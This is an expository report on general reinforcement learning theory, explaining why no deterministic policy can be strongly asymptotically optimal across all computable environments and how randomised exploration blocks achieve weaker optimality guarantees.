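# Why no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and how randomised exploration gets round this

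## Agents, unknown environments and what it means to become optimal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn by trial and error. An agent acts, sees what happens and receives a number that scores how well it is doing. It has to work out which behaviour leads to high scores. Most of the theory assumes a good deal about the agent's environment. General reinforcement learning drops nearly all of those assumptions and studies how well an agent could do if its environment might be anything that a computer program can simulate.

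We cannot expect such an agent to act well from the start, because it does not know which environment it is in. We can hope that it eventually acts as well as an agent that knew the environment all along. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined this goal in several precise ways and proved that no deterministic agent, meaning one whose history fixes its next action, can meet the strictest definition. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, later found a partly random agent that meets it, provided the agent does not plan ever further ahead. Small changes in the definitions determine whether an optimal agent exists at all.

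### Actions, rewards and histories

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite list, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Then the next step begins. The record of all actions, observations and rewards so far is the history, and $h_{<t}$ stands for everything before step $t$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. (The picture keeps the agent outside its world. That suits a chess program better than a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts in.)

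An environment is a rule that takes the whole history and the latest action and returns the next observation and reward, or probabilities for them. The dependence on the whole history makes the problem difficult. Most work in reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation, called the state, contains everything that bears on what happens next. If there are few states, the agent visits each one repeatedly and can try every action there. In a general environment, the agent may never return to the same state. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give the example of a chatbot, which never does so as a conversation goes on. Their later paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), describes a more extreme environment, which shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only if its action is the word "prime" or "composite"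 and that word correctly describes the number of the current step. A short program can run this environment, even though every step poses a new question.

A general environment may not let the agent undo its mistakes. Much of the theory rules this out by assuming ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to any state from any other. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, rejected this assumption for the real world, remarking that losing an arm is irreversible. An environment may also behave one way for a million steps and then change permanently, so an agent that has stopped testing an option cannot know that the option is still bad. This makes it hard for the agent to finish exploring, which means taking actions to learn something rather than because they look best.

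### Why all computable environments

A theory of learning agents has to specify which environments the agent might face, because no agent can learn anything in a world where the past places no constraint on the future. The usual choice is the class of all computable environments, meaning those for which a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory) can compute the outputs or their probabilities. Lattimore and Hutter argue for this class from the Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine can compute whatever anyone can intuitively compute. When applied to physics, the stronger hypothesis is that the universe itself is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise. If so, no larger class is of interest. Leike adds that a system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information and pass through only finitely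 many states in a given time, and that nothing in current physics suggests that the universe is incomputable. These arguments are not proofs, but it is hard to think of a practical task that the class leaves out. In *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, Lattimore wanted a class broad enough for one agent to learn to play chess, do the washing up and make money in finance.

The class of computable environments is also technically convenient. Programs can be listed, so the class is countable, and an agent can assign every environment in it some positive probability before it has seen anything. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly, gives simpler environments more weight and then maximises its expected reward under those weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses all computable dynamics and reward functions as the general case.

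AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class of computable environments that the first one considers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) therefore enlarges the class to include games between such agents. The computable class is broad enough for a single agent facing the world, and negative results need only part of it. Lattimore and Hutter consider only deterministic environments. A policy that fails in one of these also fails in the wider class, but a proof that a policy succeeds in the wider class must cover stochastic environments too.

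### Policies and the value of the future

A policy specifies how the agent behaves after every history it might encounter. A deterministic policy maps each history to a single action, while a stochastic (or randomised) policy maps each history to a probability distribution over actions. Neither kind has to be computable.

A deterministic policy takes the whole history as its input, so it can learn, change course and behave quite differently in different environments. It can also explore on any schedule. Its only limitation is that the history fully determines its next action. This is no disadvantage in a known environment, because with finite lists of actions and observations, bounded rewards and discounting of the kind described below, every environment has an optimal policy that is deterministic. If randomness helps, it can only be because the agent does not know which environment it is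 in.

To compare policies, we need a single number for each stream of rewards. The total may be infinite. The long-run average has a different defect, which Hutter shows with an example. An agent earns nothing until it first chooses a certain action, and then collects $(k-1)/k$ once, where $k$ is the step at which it chose. Waiting one more step always increases this reward slightly, so an agent that maximises over an endless life waits for ever and earns nothing.

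Discounting is the standard remedy. The reward at step $k$ gets a weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, from the history $h_{<t}$ onwards, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in the environment and over the policy's future coin tosses. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the weight that remains, keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a constant reward of 1/2 has value 1/2 at every step. Without this division, all values would shrink to zero as the weights ran out, and every policy's value would converge to the optimal value however the policy acted.

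The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the current step carries 0.1 of the remaining weight, the next 0.09 and the one after that 0.081, for a total of 0.271. Giving up one full reward now therefore lowers the value by 0.1.

Throughout this report, the effective horizon $H_t(p)$ is the number of steps, starting with step $t$, needed to cover a share $p$ of the remaining weight. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $H_t(1/4)$ is 3, $H_t(1/2)$ is 7 and $H_t(9/10)$ is 22, whatever the value of $t$. The formula in Lattimore and Hutter counts only the steps after step $t$, so it gives 2 for the block $t$, $t+1$, $t+2$. Later authors, including Leike and Cohen, write $H_t(\varepsilon)$ for the number of steps needed to cover all but a share $\varepsilon$, so their $H_t(0.1)$ is 22 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

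Other weights produce agents that look further ahead as they age:

| Discounting | Weight of step $k$ | Steps from $t$ that carry half the remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.9$ | $0.9^k$ | 7 |
| Subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | grows like $\sqrt{t}$ |
| Quadratic | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $t$ |
| Nearly harmonic | $1/(k \ln^2 k)$ | grows like $t^2$ |

Only the geometric agent has a bounded horizon, meaning that for each share $p$ below 1, $H_t(p)$ never exceeds some fixed limit. At step 1,000, the quadratic agent places half its weight on rewards in the next 1,000 steps and half on all later rewards. Hutter finds this appealing, since people of a given age seldom seem to plan for more years than they have already lived. But a growing horizon makes exploration harder, because a course of action may produce its reward only at the far end of the horizon, and the agent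 has to run longer and longer tests to find out.

### Three ways for the gap to close

The optimal value $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the history $h_{<t}$. The gap at step $t$ is $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much value the agent's policy $\pi$ loses from that point on. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. The gap can tend to zero in several senses, which are not equivalent.

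Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to go to zero with probability 1. Gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this standard, but a gap that returns to 0.1 infinitely often does not, however rare the returns are.

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of all the gaps so far goes to zero with probability 1. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a policy that is weakly but not strongly optimal. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the policy pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap rises from 0.081 to 0.09 to 0.1 as a late bad pull approaches, then drops to almost nothing. This happens at every late bad pull, so the gap never converges to zero and the policy is not strongly optimal. But the first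 1,024 steps contain just 11 bad pulls, each of which adds at most 1 to the sum of the gaps, so the average is already below 0.011 and keeps falling towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter admit that the averaging looks somewhat arbitrary, but they chose it as the weakest standard of its kind that still makes sense.

A policy is asymptotically optimal in mean if its expected gap at step $t$, averaged over all possible histories up to then, goes to zero as $t$ grows. Because gaps lie between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to requiring that, for any fixed positive size, the probability of a larger gap goes to zero. Suppose the gap at step $t$ is 1/2 with probability $1/t$ and otherwise 0, independently at each step. The expected gap is $1/(2t)$, which goes to zero, so the policy is optimal in mean. But the probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have an infinite sum, so with probability 1 the gap of 1/2 returns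 infinitely often, and the policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal. If we ran a thousand copies of this agent and inspected them all at some very late step, nearly all of them would be doing well, although each would continue to have occasional bad steps forever.

Strong optimality implies both of the others. Leike and colleagues note that neither of those implies the other. In the two-lever example, the average gap goes to zero but the expected gap does not, because nothing is random and the gap itself keeps returning to 0.1. For the other direction, we can divide time into blocks, with block $n$ running from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}-1$. Independently for each block, the gap is 1/2 throughout block $n$ with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise. The expected gap in block $n$ is $1/(2n)$, which goes to zero. Yet bad blocks keep occurring, and since each block is longer than all the time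 before it, the average gap at the end of a bad one is above 1/4.

If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the expected gap equals the actual gap, so optimality in mean is the same as strong optimality. A deterministic policy that is not strongly optimal in a deterministic environment is therefore not optimal in mean either, and can be at most weakly optimal there.

An agent with a stochastic policy can meet even the strong standard and still take bad actions infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper gives an example with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3. The strong standard then requires the probability of choosing the better arm to approach 1. An agent that picks the worse arm with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ meets this requirement, but still picks that arm infinitely often. The standard allows this because value is an average over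 the agent's future random choices, so a small chance of a bad action lowers it only slightly.

None of the three standards sets how quickly the gap must vanish. Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible to obtain for classes this large. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, work in the same setting with geometric discounting but use a slightly weaker standard, which requires only that the gap end up no larger than some small $\varepsilon$.

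### Traps

Both values in the gap start from the history the agent has actually reached, so the gap compares the agent with the best any policy could do from that point. It doesn't count opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

A trap is a situation from which the agent cannot recover the reward it could have had. Leike takes an extreme example from Hutter's earlier work, with two environments and two actions. In one environment, action $\alpha$ leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0, and $\beta$ leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1. In the other, the actions are swapped. The agent has no evidence when it makes its first choice, so any policy has at least an even chance of ending in hell in one of the two. Yet every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments, because from the second step onwards all actions earn the same reward and the gap to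 the optimal value is zero.

Lattimore and Hutter noticed this and thought it unavoidable when an agent has to learn in environments where some mistakes are final. The loss does show up in regret, which is the total expected reward the agent forgoes compared with following the best policy from the start. In one of the two environments, regret grows by at least 1/2 per step for ever. Guarantees about regret therefore have to exclude such cases. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most known methods with proven guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept a large number of fatal ones. Leike and colleagues make the first assumption, in a condition they call recoverability. It requires that an agent that follows the worst possible policy up to step $t$ and then switches to the best one loses almost nothing in expected value from then on, once $t$ is large.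 Given that condition and a well-behaved discount function, they prove that a policy that is optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than time. Where the condition fails, even a strongly asymptotically optimal policy can collect no reward after its first action.

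## Why every deterministic policy fails

No deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Traps are not the reason, because the standard does not penalise a policy for entering one.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments (Theorem 8, part 1). The other two parts of the theorem are that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, and that under quadratic discounting no deterministic policy is, computable or not. Laurent Orseau had proved a year earlier that Bayesian agents with a fixed prior fail to be weakly asymptotically optimal, but part 1 covers every deterministic policy, Bayesian or not.

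The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a deterministic policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment of the class. Then it must do well in a very simple environment, $\mu$, and doing well there limits how it can explore. Lattimore and Hutter use that limit to build another environment, $\nu$, which gives $\pi$ exactly the rewards it would have received in $\mu$. So $\pi$ acts the same way in both, although different actions would have earned it far more in $\nu$.

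### An environment where exploring has a price

The agent has two actions, "up" and "down", and observes only its reward. In environment $\mu$, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. The optimal policy always plays up, so the optimal value is 1/2 at every step.

Since $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal, its value in $\mu$ must converge to 1/2. This does not forbid it to play down now and then. It does limit how long a run of downs $\pi$ can keep affording. Consider a run that starts at step $t$ and lasts $H_t(1/4)$ steps, just long enough to carry a quarter of the remaining discount weight. Call such a run a full block. During the block $\pi$ earns nothing, and afterwards it earns at most 1/2 per step, so its value at the start of the block satisfies

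$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\le\; \frac12\left(1-\frac14\right) = \frac38 .$$

The optimal value is 1/2, so the gap at step $t$ is at least 1/8. If $\pi$ played full blocks infinitely often, the gap would be at least 1/8 infinitely often and would not converge to zero. Hence $\pi$ plays only finitely many full blocks in $\mu$. Let $T$ be a step after the last full block begins. From $T$ onwards, every stretch of $H_t(1/4)$ steps contains at least one up.

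### An environment with a locked reward

The environment $\nu$ is identical to $\mu$ before step $T$. From $T$ onwards up still pays 1/2, while the reward for down depends on what the agent has done:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent has completed a full block of downs that began at step } T \text{ or later,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The down that completes the block gives a reward of 1, and so does every down after it, even if the agent plays up in between.

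Now let $\pi$ act in $\nu$. Its rewards before step $T$ are the same as in $\mu$, so at step $T$ it has the same history and takes the same action. That action earns the same reward, because only a full block could change the reward and $\pi$ has not completed one. By induction, the history stays the same at every later step. The reward of 1 is always available, but $\pi$ never plays the run of downs that would reveal it.

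A policy that plays nothing but down does much better. Starting at any step $t \ge T$, it goes unpaid for at most $H_t(1/4)-1$ steps. Those steps carry no more than a quarter of the weight, since $H_t(1/4)$ is the smallest number of steps that covers a quarter. All later steps pay 1, so the policy is worth at least 3/4. Meanwhile $\pi$ never earns more than 1/2 in a step. Therefore

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; \frac34-\frac12 = \frac14 \qquad\text{for every } t \ge T .$$

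The gap does not go to zero in $\nu$, which contradicts the assumption about $\pi$ and completes the proof.

The gap in $\nu$ is at least 1/4 at every step after $T$, so its long-run average is also at least 1/4, and $\pi$ is neither weakly nor strongly asymptotically optimal in $\nu$. The policy has not done anything irreversible, because an agent in $\nu$ can unlock the reward as easily at step one million as at step $T$. The proof would therefore still work if we excluded every environment with a trap.

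### The numbers for $\gamma = 0.9$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next two steps account for 0.19 of the remaining weight and the next three for 0.271, so a full block is three downs in a row. In $\mu$, a full block lowers the value by $0.5 \times 0.271 \approx 0.14$, from 0.5 to about 0.36.

In $\nu$, an agent that plays only down from step $T$ onwards receives rewards 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. It misses the first 0.19 of the weight, so its value is 0.81. The policy $\pi$ has value 0.5, so it stays about 0.31 below the optimum. If $\pi$ has just played down twice and is about to go back to up, the loss is larger, because one more down would have earned a reward of 1 immediately and at every later step.

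A test at step 1,000 only gives information about rewards that an agent could unlock then. If all three down actions give no reward, the environment may still be the version of $\nu$ with $T = 1{,}001$. An agent therefore can't rule out $\nu$ by testing for three steps and then keeping whichever action gives more reward, even though the test looks worthwhile on these figures. It loses 0.14 if the environment is $\mu$ and gains 0.31 if it is $\nu$ and the reward is already available.

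Three example policies each fail in at least one of these environments. One that always plays up is optimal in $\mu$ but fails in every version of $\nu$. A second plays three downs at the start of every thousand steps for a billion steps, then settles on whichever action has given the best reward. It finds the reward if $T$ comes early enough, but misses it in every version of $\nu$ where $T$ comes after the last test. A third plays three downs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for ever, and switches to down permanently once down has given a reward of 1. It discovers the reward whatever $T$ is, and plays optimally from then on. But it fails in $\mu$, because the gap returns to 0.14 at every test. The tests become very rare, but strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to converge to zero.

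A cleverer deterministic policy still either plays full blocks infinitely often in $\mu$ and fails there, or eventually stops playing them and fails in $\nu$. Studying its history for signs that the environment is about to change doesn't help, because in $\mu$ the history contains only its own actions, each followed by the usual reward.

The same construction works for agents that look less far ahead or much further:

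| Discounting | Length of a full block | Value it costs in $\mu$ | Value of always playing down in $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 step | 0.250 | 1 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 3 steps | 0.136 | 0.810 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 29 steps | 0.126 | 0.755 |
| Quadratic, at step 3,000 | 1,000 steps | 0.125 | 0.750 |

For the quadratic agent, the block always lasts about a third of the time the agent has already lived. In $\nu$, the reward starts on the last down of the block because of the short-sighted agent with $\gamma = 0.5$. If it started one step later, always playing down would be worth only 0.5 to this agent, no more than always playing up, and the proof would fail for it.

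Any fixed share below a half would work as well as a quarter. The argument also rules out policies that only guarantee eventually staying within a fixed gap of the optimal value, if that gap is small enough.

### What a program for the second environment needs

The proof applies to any deterministic policy $\pi$, computable or not. The policy could look up answers to undecidable problems in a table, or read its actions from an infinite list of random digits fixed in advance.

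Unlike $\pi$, which may be uncomputable, the environment $\nu$ must be computable, because $\pi$ is only required to do well in environments in the class. A program for $\nu$ must specify the rewards, track the current run of downs, compute the length of a full block, and contain the whole number $T$. It doesn't need to contain $\pi$, because $T$ is the only information about $\pi$ that it uses.

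There may be no method for finding $T$ from a description of $\pi$, but this does not matter, because the class includes every program, whether or not anyone knows which one to pick. Any step later than $T$ works equally well, so $\pi$ fails in infinitely many environments. Many of these have short programs, because we can round $T$ up to a power of ten, and even an enormous power of ten takes little space to write down.

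Part 2 of the theorem uses a cruder environment, which gives reward 1 for any action $\pi$ does not take. A program for that environment must run $\pi$ as a subroutine, so the argument covers only computable policies. Leike and Hutter avoid this restriction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), much as part 1 does. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For each rival to a policy $\pi$, they construct an environment that gives reward 1 for ever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action after one particular history, and 0 for ever if it does not. The environment is computable even when $\pi$ is not, because its program contains only that history and action rather than $\pi$ itself.

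Both $\mu$ and $\nu$ are simple enough that, for $\gamma = 0.9$, a machine with a fixed amount of memory can run either. The theorem therefore holds for a far smaller class than all computable environments, namely $\mu$ together with the versions of $\nu$ for $T = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The class must include versions with arbitrarily late $T$. If $T$ were never later than 1,000, a deterministic policy could play one full block starting at step 1,001, then keep taking the better action, and it would be strongly asymptotically optimal in the whole class.

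This also limits how much we can conclude from the theorem about any agent with a finite life. Designers can make $T$ as late as they like by having the agent explore for longer, so the failure may come long after anyone has stopped using the agent. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour, and they call for definitions of intelligent behaviour that capture it.

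### Why the discount function has to be computable

Finally, the program for $\nu$ must compute the length of a full block, $H_t(1/4)$, for every step $t$ at which a run of downs might begin. The condition on the discount function ensures that it can. The length is constant for geometric discounting and about $t/3$ for quadratic discounting, so it is easy to compute in both cases. Lattimore and Hutter point out that all the well-known discount functions are computable.

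They also think it likely that some uncomputable discount functions allow a strongly asymptotically optimal policy, though they expect these functions to be pathological. This might happen if an agent's effective horizon outgrows every computable function of time. Any run that a computable environment requires before giving a reward has computable length, so for this agent it would eventually carry a negligible share of the remaining weight. The agent could then keep repeating such runs while its gap in $\mu$ went to zero. This removes one obstacle but doesn't prove that a strongly optimal policy exists, because the agent would still have to learn everything else about its environment.

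Hutter once suggested a discount function that gives step $t$ the weight $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $t$, and thought it might have nice theoretical properties. Part 1 does not apply to this function because no Turing machine can compute $K$. Lattimore and Hutter list extending their theorem to more discount functions as an open problem.

### The step that uses determinism

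The proof needs determinism for its earlier claim that a full block lowers the value at the step where the block begins. The later conclusion that $\pi$ acts alike in $\mu$ and $\nu$ does not depend on determinism. A stochastic policy that receives the same rewards in both environments chooses its actions with the same probabilities in both, and if it never completed a full block after $T$, it would miss the reward in the same way.

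For their deterministic setting, Lattimore and Hutter define value as the discounted reward that the policy goes on to receive. The definition needs no expectation because $\mu$ and $\pi$ together determine the entire future. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\pi$ will play down at the next three steps, its value now is at most 0.36. Infinitely many full blocks would therefore produce infinitely many large gaps between the optimal value and $\pi$'s value, so a strongly asymptotically optimal $\pi$ can have only finitely many full blocks.

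The value of a stochastic policy is an average over coin tosses that the agent has not yet made. Take a policy that plays down with probability 1/10 at every step, independently of the past. In $\mu$ its value is always 0.45, even at a step where the next three tosses all come out as down, because the chance of this was only one in a thousand beforehand. This policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal, since its gap stays at 0.05. But it plays full blocks infinitely often with probability 1, and its gap never reaches the 1/8 that the proof derives from a full block. For stochastic policies, infinitely many full blocks therefore do not imply large gaps, so there need not be a last block, and hence no $T$ from which to construct $\nu$.

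A deterministic policy would not gain the same advantage by using coin tosses recorded in advance. The recorded list fixes when each block will come, so the value just before a block fully reflects the coming block.

Leike points out that, because the two environments are deterministic, the theorem also rules out deterministic policies that are asymptotically optimal in mean. This leaves only weak asymptotic optimality for deterministic policies.

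### What exactly has to stop

Lattimore and Hutter say the key insight is that strong asymptotic optimality essentially implies that "exploration must eventually cease". After that, the environment can change without the agent discovering the difference. This is a good guide to the proof, but it is somewhat stronger than what the proof shows, which is that a strongly optimal deterministic policy's full blocks must cease in $\mu$. Whether the policy must also give up shorter tests depends on the discounting.

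With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\pi$ can play down only finitely often in $\mu$. Each down lowers $\pi$'s value by 0.05 whenever it is played, so infinitely many downs, however isolated, would keep the gap from converging to zero. The same conclusion holds for any geometric discount function.

Under quadratic discounting, step $t$ carries $1/(t+1)$ of the remaining weight. Suppose a policy plays down at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and up at all other steps. At step $t$, its future downs reduce its value by less than $1/t$ in total, so the gap in $\mu$ goes to zero even though the policy never stops playing down. This exploration doesn't help in $\nu$, where isolated downs earn no reward and a run of downs has to last for about a third of the agent's age. Far-sighted agents can explore forever with a loss that goes to zero, but only in stretches that are short compared with their horizon.

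The argument also depends on exploration reducing reward, and Lattimore and Hutter chose $\mu$ so that it does. In an environment where both actions give reward 1/2, any mixture of ups and downs is optimal, so a policy could keep playing full blocks of down for ever without losing any value.

Blocks that cover a quarter of the horizon would not be enough to find every locked reward. Leike describes a family of environments in which the ordinary reward is small, $\varepsilon/2$, and the agent can reach a better one only by exploring for so long that just a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight remains. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ordinary action gives a reward of 0.05 and the exploration takes 22 steps. A reward of 1 at every step after that is worth about 0.1 at the outset, twice as much as always taking the ordinary action. An agent that always stops exploring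 after 21 steps never learns of it. Across the family, the better reward may become reachable at any time, so an agent that has explored once has to explore again later. Leike concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon.

Leike and colleagues give this requirement as the reason deterministic policies fail. A policy must play infinitely many blocks to succeed in the environments with a locked reward, but each block a deterministic policy plays in $\mu$ reopens the gap between its value and the optimal value.

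### From "no agent" to "no deterministic policy"

In the abstract of their 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter state without qualification that "no agent can satisfy the strong version" of asymptotic optimality. This is correct under their definitions, because they define a policy as a function from histories to actions. Yet the weakly optimal agent they construct explores at random times and with random actions, and they remark that it is essentially a stochastic policy. In discussing part 2, they also note that a computable stochastic policy could perhaps be weakly asymptotically optimal, although they thought this unlikely. They attached no such reservation to part 1.

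Four years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which Hutter co-wrote with Leike, still used the broad reading. It contains a table of proposed standards for general agents, with the main difficulty of each. The entry for strong asymptotic optimality is "impossible", with a reference to Theorem 8. Leike and Hutter concluded that weak asymptotic optimality was the only nontrivial standard that an agent could meet. They were unhappy with it because an agent can satisfy it by walking into traps, and they ended by asking what a good standard would be.

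The restriction to deterministic policies appeared in 2016. In their paper on Thompson sampling, Leike and colleagues, including Lattimore and Hutter, wrote that strong asymptotic optimality was impossible for deterministic policies and that the stochastic case was an open question. In his thesis later that year, Leike added the word "deterministic" to the theorem and stressed that it holds only for such policies. The thesis also revises the 2015 table, replacing the separate entries for strong and weak asymptotic optimality with a single entry that is no longer marked "impossible".

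The proof needed no correction, since it had always been about deterministic policies. But anyone who took the 2015 table at face value had no reason to look for a strongly optimal agent of any kind. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues cited the 2011 theorem as a result about deterministic policies and noted that nobody yet knew whether a stochastic policy could be strongly optimal. They proved that it can, for agents with a bounded horizon.

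## Staying deterministic with a weaker standard or a smaller class of environments

To keep the policy deterministic, a designer can relax either of the theorem's other conditions, the strong standard or the very large class of environments. Lattimore and Hutter relaxed the standard in the same paper as the theorem. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) uses a smaller class and proves a stronger guarantee.

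### The case for judging an agent by its average

Lattimore and Hutter believe that an agent can learn the true environment only if it is allowed to make serious errors in a share of time steps that shrinks to zero. A deterministic agent that never stops testing neglected actions will keep making such errors in some environments, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal, however rare the errors become.

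The policy that plays three downs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on shows how harsh the strong standard is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each down in $\mu$ adds at most 1/2 to the sum of all gaps. The nine tests in the first billion steps therefore add at most 13.5, so the average gap is at most about one part in 70 million. Yet this policy fails the strong standard, as does the one that always plays up and never looks for anything better. The weak standard separates agents that keep learning from agents that don't. The first policy meets it in both $\mu$ and $\nu$, while the second fails because its average gap in $\nu$ approaches 0.31.

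### A policy that explores in random blocks

To show that the weak standard can be met in all deterministic computable environments, Lattimore and Hutter put those environments in a list. At each step the agent uses the first environment in the list that is consistent with the whole history as its model, and it normally plays the action that is optimal in that model. At step $n$ it also starts an exploration block with probability $1/n$, regardless of the history. The block lasts $\log n$ steps (natural logarithm), and the agent chooses each action in it by a fair coin toss. The construction uses two actions for convenience, but any finite number would work.

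The expected number of exploratory steps up to step $n$ is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\log k}{k} \;\approx\; \frac{(\log n)^2}{2}.$$

| Steps so far | Expected number of blocks | Length of a new block | Expected exploratory steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 7 | 24 | 2.4% |
| 1 million | 14 | 14 | 95 | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 21 | 21 | 215 | 0.00002% |

Lattimore and Hutter mention a stricter form of the weak standard that requires the number of serious errors to grow more slowly than $\log n$. Their policy would fail it. About half of its exploratory steps in $\mu$ are downs, which gives about $(\log n)^2/4$ serious errors by step $n$, and this eventually exceeds any multiple of $\log n$.

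Theorem 11 of their paper shows that under geometric discounting this policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The proof starts from the fact that the agent changes its model only finitely many times. An environment that disagrees with the history once will disagree with every longer history, so the agent only moves down the list. It can't move past the true environment, which always agrees with the history.

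That final model may be wrong. Suppose the average gap in value between the optimal policy and the model's policy keeps returning to some $\varepsilon > 0$. Then steps $n$ with a gap of at least $\varepsilon/4$ are so common that the sum of $1/n$ over them is infinite. Since blocks start independently at each step $n$ with probability $1/n$, infinitely many start at such steps.

At each of these steps, a short experiment would refute the model. The experiment is to take either the actions that are optimal under the model for the next $h$ steps or the actions that are truly optimal. If the model predicted the rewards of both sequences correctly, and $h$ covered nearly all of the discount weight, the policy that is optimal under the model could not be much worse than the truly optimal one. So at least one of the two sequences must produce an outcome that is impossible under the model. Under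 geometric discounting, $h$ depends on $\varepsilon$ but not on the time, and every late block is longer than $h$. Coin tosses reproduce a given sequence of $h$ actions with probability $2^{-h}$. With infinitely many attempts, one succeeds with probability 1 and refutes the model, which contradicts the assumption that the model was final.

The value lost to exploration itself also vanishes on average. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 22 steps account for 90% of the remaining weight. Of the first million steps, at most about 410 on average lie inside a block or within 22 steps before one. At every other step, future exploration lowers the value by at most 0.1, and a longer window would make this bound as small as we like.

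No one could run the agent, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. But Lattimore and Hutter note that for a class that a program can list, a computer with a source of random bits could carry out the policy. Their example is the class of deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards.

### Why the blocks have to lengthen

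Blocks of any fixed length would be too short for some locked rewards, as in Leike's example of the agent that always stops after 21 steps, and starting the blocks at random times does not fix this. If every block lasted ten steps and a reward needed eleven downs in a row, exploration would unlock it only when two blocks ran together, which happens only finitely often with starting probabilities of $1/n$. Blocks of length $\log n$ eventually become longer than any such reward requires.

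How soon they succeed depends on the lock. In the environment $\nu$ with its three-down lock, if the reward becomes available at step one million, a 14-step block has about a 65% chance of containing three downs in a row, and the agent has an even chance of finding the reward before step three million. With the eleven-down lock, blocks become long enough at around step 60,000, but eleven downs in a row are so unlikely that an agent relying on coin tosses needs on the order of $10^{36}$ steps for an even chance. Theorem 11 covers both cases because it guarantees nothing about speed.

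Lattimore and Hutter expect the theorem to extend to effective horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of time. Part 3 of their impossibility theorem shows that it cannot extend to horizons that grow in proportion to time.

### Writing down the coin tosses in advance

The policy uses chance to decide when a block starts and to choose the actions inside it. We can make all these random choices before the agent starts and record them in two infinite lists. The length of the history determines which entry the agent reads, so the history fixes every action and the policy is deterministic.

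Theorem 11 shows that a random pair of lists works with probability 1 in each environment separately. The class is countable, and a countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero, so a random pair works in every environment at once with probability 1. At least one such pair therefore exists, and fixing it gives a deterministic policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter also name lists that would work, namely Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every statistical test for randomness that a program can specify. They only sketch this version, describe its proof as "somewhat delicate" and warn that it may not extend nicely to stochastic environments. No program can print such lists, which fits part 2 of the impossibility theorem, that no computable deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal.

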